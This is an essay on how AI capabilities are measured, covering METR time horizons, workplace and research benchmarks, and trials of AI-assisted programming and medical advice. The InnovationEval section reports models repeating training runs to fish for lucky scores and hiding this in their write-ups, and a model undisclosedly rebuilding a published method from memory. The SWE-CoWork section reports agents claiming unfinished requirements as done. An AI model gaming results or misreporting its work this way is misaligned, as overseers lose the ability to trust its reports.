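For example, a model with a ten-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 completes half of all ten-hour tasks, 35% of 20-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is two hours. By the same formula, its 99% horizon would be only three minutes, which matters to an employer who can't check every result. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

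The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

METR's people start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or freelancer would, so someone who already knows the project might need much less time. The tasks are also "cleaner" than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that software can score. METR found that horizons grew at a similar exponential pace in other fields, but their lengths differed greatly. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

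### The same task six times

A 50% success rate could mean that a model has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half the tasks and never completes the others. METR found that GPT-5 was in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

These results don't fit the simple model of independent errors. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success in each attempt at every task, it would succeed in all six attempts on only 1.6% of tasks. It did so on a third of them, so most of its failures were due to the particular task rather than to chance.

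For an employer, this reduces the value of retries and makes experience with the model more useful. If we assume that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, six attempts would produce at least one success on 66% of tasks, compared with 98% if it had a 50% chance on every task. The average score doesn't show which tasks belong to the reliable third, but an employer that has found out can delegate those with some confidence.

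### How firm the horizons are

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 long tasks have times from human attempts, and METR estimated the rest. Although neither model had changed, the new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Because estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days.

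The estimates became less certain as models completed more of the long tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but advises against taking the exact figure literally (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The choice of statistical method also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

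Two outside analyses looked at the human times. In one of them, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for the fact that METR often has only a few human attempts, or none that succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

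If people took twice as long on every task as METR estimates, every model's time horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. The measure is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how long a task they can handle. An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend, for instance if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

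Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. Across 26 AI systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. So going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's trend hard to interpret, but it doesn't suggest that recent gains were easy, since leading models passed the 30-minute mark before March 2025.

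### The November 2026 update

METR then added much longer tasks and some that software can't mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase per year, compared with a little over threefold when they doubled every seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though most of the human times in the new set are estimates. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. On coding and optimisation tasks, public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

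Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

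Models are nevertheless improving at work that requires judgement. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for this kind of work, because there are too few judgement tasks and no agreed unit for the quality of an evaluation. The METR staff's scores may also reflect METR's particular needs, just as Epoch AI's house style made its trial harder.

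### Code that passes its tests

Researchers can compare automatic marking of code with human judgement of the same work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), an online summary, reports that the maintainers who reviewed AI-written code for METR rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

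The maintainers accepted about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, but they also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which the projects had already merged. Such an AI-written change was therefore about three quarters as likely to be accepted as a human-written one.

The comparison still helps explain why gains on automatically marked tasks may not fully carry over. An agent that breaks a program's login page can find out by running the tests. If it names functions against the project's conventions or duplicates existing code, every test still passes and it has no reason to look again. METR reports the same pattern more generally, with agents doing substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it, and worse on messy tasks than on clean ones.

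### A working day with simulated colleagues

Long jobs usually involve other people, who have information the worker needs and sometimes change their minds. Two benchmarks from late 2026 simulate this but still grade the results automatically, so they test coordination over many steps separately from taste.

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) places an agent in a simulated company for a nine-hour working day. The agent has a company handbook, nine business systems and 15 simulated colleagues. While new events keep arriving, it has to carry out its routine duties and run a cross-department project, parts of which only colleagues can complete. It gets credit for the day only if it fulfils every required responsibility and does nothing the rules prohibit.

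Claude Fable 5.2 completed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The best result is remarkable for such a strict standard. Fable 5.2 was also among the top two models on Epoch AI's index, so at least in this case, high general benchmark performance went with the best result here. But a company would want an agent to work reliably for more than a day. If the days were independent, an agent that succeeds on 69.6% of them would get through a five-day week without a serious failure 16% of the time.

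Results were much lower in software development. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents 101 assignments in real code projects, each with a brief handover note and 26 simulated colleagues who knew different parts of what the customer wanted. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the new features but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

Agents had more trouble getting all the requirements than finding the right people to ask. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents didn't return to questions that a colleague had put off. When Xuan supplied all the requirements at the start, the share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points for both GPT-6 Astra and a model called Seed Evolving, but neither completed more assignments. This matches the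 earlier calculation for a report with ten requirements, where meeting 80% of requirements instead of 65% still left most reports unacceptable.

The agents also misjudged their own work. Of the requirements they reported as finished, 31% failed the tests. A manager who receives such a report has to check everything, because the agent's list of finished items doesn't show which ones are faulty.

Neither benchmark fully reproduces an office. Simulated colleagues don't take offence at repeated reminders, and the creators must decide in advance what counts as a completed duty. The 70% on ORGWorld and the 8% on SWE-CoWork can't be compared directly because the two studies used different tasks and different sets of models.

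### Research from idea to result

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is a long task that requires judgement. An agent has to invent a method for training AI models, which is then compared with one that human researchers had recently published. In the first round, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen SDPO. Each got 3,000 GPU hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

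Fable 5 made no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, apparently by reusing older methods it had access to. Its version also slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared results after similar running times, Sol's share of the gains was 15%.

Both models then exaggerated what they had done. After making little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described these repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Developers who publish the best of many variants on a leaderboard benefit from the same kind of luck. A research manager would have had to read the logs to discover that neither model had found a useful new technique.

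The models had trouble carrying out a research idea as well as finding one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the paper's method from memory, without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result.

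The comparison is hard on the models because Epoch AI chose SDPO for having worked, and most human attempts to invent a training method probably fail too. It would be fairer to compare the models with a researcher who had the same computing budget and no guarantee of success. The evaluation also covers only one invention so far. Owen and Bye emphasise that progress has been very fast, with recent models scoring far better than those of a year earlier would have.

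InnovationEval also shows that judgement matters when feedback is slow or takes a lot of resources, even if the answer can eventually be checked. A computer could calculate the final score, but each experiment used a good part of the budget, so the agents had to decide which ideas to test and whether a small improvement was real.

### Real tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have published data on how their models perform on tasks from their own staff. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on these tasks than on METR's original ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the companies' data to calculate horizons for real work. According to Faisal, the horizons at 80% success were about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR-style horizons for the same models were 41 times as long for Google and 33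 times as long for OpenAI. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index because METR hadn't measured them directly.

Part of this gap probably exists because METR's task times are for newcomers, while a company's are for engineers who know their own code. A job that would take a newcomer two hours might take one of these engineers 20 minutes, so the company's data would count it as a 20-minute task.

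Impossible tasks could also have a large effect, an objection that Naam discusses too. Take the model from the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two, and suppose that 15% of the tasks it receives can't be done, however short they are, perhaps because nobody gave it access to a file. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it now has to complete 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon falls from two hours to 24 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to 6.6 hours. The fivefold drop in the 80% horizon wouldn't explain a 33-fold gap by itself, but together with the difference in background knowledge it could explain much of it.

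For the employer, though, it makes little difference whether a task fails because the model is weak or because the request lacked a file. The short horizons may understate the models' ability and still describe fairly well what a company gets when it hands over work without first supplying what is missing.

### A lasting gap or a delay

The weaker results on judgement have two plausible interpretations. One is that the gap will last because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, so it works best when a computer can recognise success quickly and cheaply, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify. A fourth measure, in which models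 had no external tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had too little earlier data to be confident in that result.

An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects accepted more than twice as many of them as people did. Developers could use AI judges to reward work that has no simple answer, but a model trained to satisfy a judge like this one might learn to produce attractive pictures of badly made 3D objects.

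The other interpretation is that judgement improves in the same way as checkable work, only later. Claude Opus 5.5's rise to the borderline on designing evaluations supports this, as does the growth METR found in other fields. The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores also supports it, since a computer can't easily mark most of the index's projects.

The delay depends on how fast horizons grow on each kind of work. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real tasks also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's METR-style estimates in 18 months. If they doubled half as fast, they would take three years, and the gap would keep growing in the meantime.

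Naam thinks the horizon grows more slowly on real work, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much less between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. But four months is a short period, and staff may give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it, which would hold down the measured horizon even as the model improved.

The evidence for a delay is stronger for work that people can recognise as good when they see it, such as a ring design or a proposed evaluation, because developers can collect human judgements and train models on them. The evidence is weaker for choices such as a research direction, whose value may take months to emerge. No study has yet tracked models' performance on such choices for long enough to show a trend.

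## What happens when people and organisations use the models

Most of the evidence so far concerns what a model produces by itself. Even excellent output may not give better results for the people who rely on it. Suppose a housing office's new model drafts flawless decision letters from the facts it is given. A caseworker saves time only if they give it the right facts and can tell which drafts are ready to send. The office decides more applications only if writing letters was what held them up. If every applicant waits six weeks for an inspector, faster drafting will barely shorten the total wait.

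Researchers need to measure separately what a model does alone, what a person achieves with it and what an organisation gains from it. They have made careful measurements in software, medicine and AI research.

### Programmers who worked more slowly with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. The tasks took two hours on average,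 and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). After the trial, the programmers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

The programmers could ignore the AI on any task where they thought it wouldn't help, so part of the slowdown probably came from misjudging when it would. Screen recordings show that with AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also said the model lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best, where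 the model could help least.

Becker and colleagues fixed the task list before randomly choosing which tasks would allow AI, because AI can inflate other measures of output. Earlier workplace studies found gains of 14% to 51% by counting lines of code, saved changes or submitted pieces of work. In METR's trial, programmers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had forecast the work would take. They also took longer, so they wrote roughly a quarter more code per hour actually worked. Counting lines would therefore have shown a large productivity gain in the same sessions.

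The setting was difficult for the models because the programmers were experts in their own code, and their projects averaged 1.1 million lines and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues think AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Two earlier experiments with set tasks found time savings of 21% and 56%, although the 56% was for writing a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues' trial was also small, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero effect.

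### Why METR could not repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) published results in February that point in the opposite direction from those of the first trial.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
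| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates are consistent with no effect, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit of AI. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of its keenest users declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

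A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. For example, a programmer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, with AI cutting five of them to two hours each and the other five to nine. Using AI on everything would reduce the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the programmer keeps the first five tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a drop from 50 hours to 45, a saving of 10%.

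METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks he or she was randomly assigned to do without it. Others ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't easily say how long a single task had taken.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR nevertheless reads the new data as a sign that recent models speed programmers up materially. The 19% slowdown therefore describes a particular group of experts using the tools of early 2025, when the longest time horizon was about an hour. It does not measure the effect of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and even the second trial is several model generations old. The finding that self-reports can be wrong has lasted better. Experienced people used a tool for months and thought it had saved them time when it had slowed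 them down.

### Members of the public with a medical question

The programmers in METR's trial could at least tell good code from bad. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms usually can't judge the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how they get on. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. Bean and colleagues then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

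The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition, first when given the whole scenario directly and then in conversation with participants.

| Model | Alone | In conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants using a model named a relevant condition in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The models' rate of naming relevant conditions was about 26 percentage points lower in conversation with participants than when they worked alone, and the rate in participants' final answers was at least 34 points lower still. Command R+ performed worst alone but mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation, yet its users listed the fewest in their final answers. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but they give no sign that the model that performed best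 alone was the best one for people to use.

The first loss happened largely because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant added more later. The models' responses were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

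The second loss happened because participants couldn't pick out the correct suggestions. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

People without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13) compared with people who used one, which is enough to raise a 34% chance to about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. The models working alone chose the correct action in only 56.3% of cases, so better conversations could not have helped much with that choice.

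Bean and colleagues also checked whether ordinary benchmarks could have predicted the results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and compared each model's accuracy with its users' results, scenario by scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored under 20%. Tests with AI-simulated patients produced better results than those with real participants, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated.

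The comparison covers three models of a similar generation, all now old, so it is better evidence of how well people did with those models than of whether a much better model would help them more. A newer model might prompt people for symptoms they forgot to mention. The participants were also imagining an illness from a written description, and someone who is actually ill may notice more, or panic.

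The problem can persist even when the users are experts. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance, although the AI alone was more accurate than they were.

### Doctors and models on simulated cases

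Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, produced a much stronger result in October 2026. Like the chatbots in the British trial, it doesn't receive the whole case at the start, so it has to ask questions and order tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science*, the system reached the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors working alone with reference materials scored 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

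MAI-DxO has one model play five doctors, who propose diagnoses, choose tests, look for evidence against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check the reasoning. In one case, a patient had weak legs, repeated falls, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on the nerves and ordered one test after another without finding the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with a past stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and confirmed scurvy.

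This is partly evidence for transfer. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models rather than from Microsoft's arrangement of them. Models that gained on general benchmarks thus also gained at a task that requires gathering evidence over many steps.

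But the simulation removes the step at which the British participants failed. The system questions a written record instead of a patient, who might forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or ignore the advice. The comparison with generalists also favours the system, since cases this hard usually go to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a hospital study in which real patients will talk to the system.

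### Students with an AI tutor

A good answer from the model can matter less in a school, where the aim is for students to learn to do the work themselves. Suppose students who use an AI tutor raise their mathematics scores by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average student up to about the 60th percentile. If only one student in ten uses the tutor, the school's average rises by 0.025 standard deviations. Most trials that give some schools access and compare them with the rest would be unable to detect so small a difference, even though the tutor helps the students who use it. A school deciding whether to buy the tutor would still have to account for the students who won't use it.

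An AI tutor could also lower students' exam marks, even if their homework improves, when they let it do the exercises they would have learned from. A more capable tutor could lower marks further because it would leave students less to do. Benchmark scores don't measure how students will use the tutor.

### Faster progress inside an AI company

AI companies should be among the first to benefit from better models. Their staff know the tools well, much of their work is programming, and they can use a new model before anyone else. From August to October 2026, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up its research. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

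The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

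METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, on the central estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also says AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement.

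The progress in question is mostly on benchmarks. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's own warning that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that software can grade. The result shows that AI helps an organisation raise its models' scores. Whether AI also helps the organisation make more useful models depends on how well scores transfer, so the result can't prove that they do. It is still strong evidence that the models are useful in at least one demanding job, because raising those scores is difficult research that people do for a living.

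Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to put it together.

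### From faster researchers to faster research

Doubling an organisation's progress may require a much larger change for each person in it. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who took no part in METR's assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on both the computation used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If computation grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

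Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, a simple economic model gives

discoveries = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With a fixed supply of computing power, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour, so the range of two to three becomes four to nine. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, and Cotra allows for this with a final estimate of about ten. By the same formula, a tool that doubled each researcher's output would speed up discovery by 41%.

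Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up. That is close to the estimate, but the programmers METR studied were wrong even about whether AI was helping them. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

The amount of code written is also an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. The programmers in METR's study wrote extra lines while working more slowly, which is a reason to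 doubt the assumption.

### Why the wider economy can lag behind

If a tenfold increase in labour only doubles progress at a company full of AI experts, ordinary organisations may gain little even from a model that can do much of their work. Four factors can limit the gain.

Organisations have to pay for checking a new model's work. At a housing office, a family may lose its home if a caseworker signs a wrong letter, so staff need to read the first letters from a new model closely. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the letters contain a serious error, the office would have to check about 300 in a row without finding one. It would have to start the count again with each new model. The office may keep paying for checks long after the letters have become reliable, because it doesn't yet know that they have.

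Missing context causes a different delay. METR's programmers knew things about their projects that they had never written down, and the participants in the medical trial left out symptoms that mattered. An organisation can fix some of this by recording what its staff know and giving the model access to the files, but that work takes time and does not depend on the model's ability.

Low adoption limits the gain even from an excellent tool, as with the tutor that only one student in ten uses. For an organisation, the gain is a product:

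hours saved = share of staff who use the model × share of their work it suits × time it saves on that work

If 30% of a housing office's staff use a model for 40% of their work and it halves the time that work takes, the office saves 6% of its hours. A better model that saved 70% of the time instead of 50% would raise this to 8.4%. Persuading another 30% of the staff to use the old model would raise it to 12%. A large improvement in ability can therefore be hard to see in an organisation's accounts, though a better model may also attract more users and suit more of the work.

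The remaining obstacle is a bottleneck elsewhere in the process. An office that saves 12% of its hours still won't house anyone sooner if it has too few inspectors. It may cut its costs or move some caseworkers to inspections, but retraining them could take a year. Bottlenecks vary widely between organisations. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would obviously stop progress there from speeding up further over the next year.

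### The case that the tests overstate ability

A simpler explanation for the lag is that the models are worse at real work than their scores suggest. Gaming and the preference for tasks that are easy to grade are two possible reasons. Hong and colleagues also point out that benchmark makers often design a test to distinguish new models from old ones, so a high score need not mean that a model works as well as a person.

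METR (2025) gave a small number of the tasks from its first trial to an agent working alone. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Becker and colleagues describe similar attempts in which the agent got the core of the task right but left out documentation or important tests. This evidence suggests that part of the programmers' slowdown came from the model's unfinished work, regardless of how they used it.

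The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the problem is how people use the model, a company should train its staff, write down what they know and redesign the work around the model. If the problem is the model itself, most of that effort will be wasted until a better model is available. Several observations would help to distinguish the explanations.

| Observation | If use lags behind ability | If tests overstate ability |
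|---|---|---|
| A model does a whole real job with all the context, and experts judge the result blind | The work is usually acceptable | The work usually needs major repair |
| The same people use the same model for a year | Their gains keep growing | Their gains soon level off |
| Researchers record how users spend their time | Users mostly check work that turns out to be right | Users mostly fix work that turns out to be wrong |
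| New firms build their work around AI from the start | They gain far more than established firms | They gain about as little |

The evidence on whether failures come from the models' ability or from how people use them differs by field. In the British medical trial, the models nearly always named a relevant condition when they had the full scenario, so most of the failure to identify conditions arose in use. The models' own ability was also a serious limit in choosing care. In research and design work, the leading models fell short of Epoch AI's standard even with roughly the information a new employee would get, which suggests that their ability was the limit.

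In METR's first trial, the programmers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and most had to make major changes to the model's code. Both findings suggest that the models' limited ability was the main problem in early 2025, although 50 hours may be too short to learn a new way of working.

The change between METR's two trials is harder to interpret. If AI went from hindering programmers to helping them within a year, better models are an obvious explanation, but the programmers had also had a year to practise and learn which tasks to hand over. In a fairer test, researchers would randomly assign experienced users to last year's model or this year's, on the same kinds of task. They could then compare any difference between the two groups with the difference in the models' benchmark scores.

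## What a test needs in order to predict work

A trial that randomly assigns staff to different models can take months, and developers may release newer models before it ends, so most buyers will keep relying on tests. Test makers can do a lot to help scores predict performance at work, but almost every improvement costs money or makes the scores less precise.

### Choosing the tasks

A customs broker, which prepares import declarations for clients, could test a model on 200 declarations drawn at random from last year's files. The model's success rate would be a fair estimate of its success rate on similar declarations. Without a sampling rule, test makers tend to choose tasks that are easy to collect or mark, and the score may hold only for those tasks. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% took all their items from readily available data, and only 17.1% used any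 random sampling.

The broker can sample from a full record of its work, but the makers of a general benchmark usually have no such record. O*NET, a US government database, covers about 1,000 occupations, but its descriptions are vague. For example, it lists "develop solutions involving computer hardware and software" as a task for computer researchers. Epoch AI has therefore written its own list for AI research, with over sixty tasks in six categories, including watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. Readers can use such a list to see which parts of a job a rising score covers. However, someone has to keep the list up to date, and it may include steps that people need but AI systems can skip, such as writing memos to colleagues.

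Broad coverage also takes a lot of labour. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) derived more than 3,000 text-based tasks from O*NET and collected over 17,000 evaluations from people who work in the relevant jobs. Their preliminary results show little sign that AI abilities surge in small groups of tasks, which is mild evidence that gains spread across different kinds of work.

Realistic files and interruptions also keep a model from doing well only because someone has already found the relevant facts and defined the problem. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, has 50 simulated assignments with a total of 1,789 files. In one, a client asks whether to sell her former home in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't warn her that a sale after about the end of August 2027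 wouldn't qualify. It would have received full marks on a test that covered only the two dates. To test for such omissions, test makers have to write the files and decide in advance what a competent professional would notice.

Private or newly written tasks guard against leaked answers, but their makers have to keep replacing them, and the new ones may be easier or harder. Testing people on both the old and new tasks helps separate a change in difficulty from the effect of prior knowledge. Mantell and Stewart report on Epoch AI's tests with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* and its 2026 sequel, which models know less about. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. Top human players win an estimated 85% and 95%, which suggests that the sequel is easier at that setting. Their odds of winning are about 3.4 times as high in the sequel,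 compared with 2.6 times for Astra. The lower difficulty could therefore explain all of Astra's improvement, and familiarity with the original may have helped Astra slightly in that game.

### Marking the work

An easy way to find wrong answer keys is to compare the answers of several strong models. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 multiple-choice questions. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had wrong keys. This method can't find errors that the models share with the key.

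Agent tasks need closer checking because the instructions, files or grader may be faulty. Human review took an average of three hours per task in Terminal-Bench 2, according to jonathanpgabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken*. Skipping this review can lead people to rely on a flawed benchmark. OpenAI had been recommending SWE-bench Pro for five months when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

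Human reviewers catch finished work that looks good but is faulty, such as the bathroom design that an AI judge passed in the freelance tests. Human review is slow, and experts often disagree, so a careful test needs at least two reviewers for some of the work.

Publishing results by task type lets buyers weight the results by their own mix of tasks, but each result is then based on fewer tasks. If a test has 200 tasks and a model completes half of them, the margin of error is about 7 points. If the tasks are split into ten groups of 20, the margin for a group in which the model completes half is about 22 points.

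### Running the models

A model can score well on one run by luck, so Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which is affordable because the questions are short. On InnovationEval, where each agent tries to invent a training method, the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and doing 16 runs would multiply that cost.

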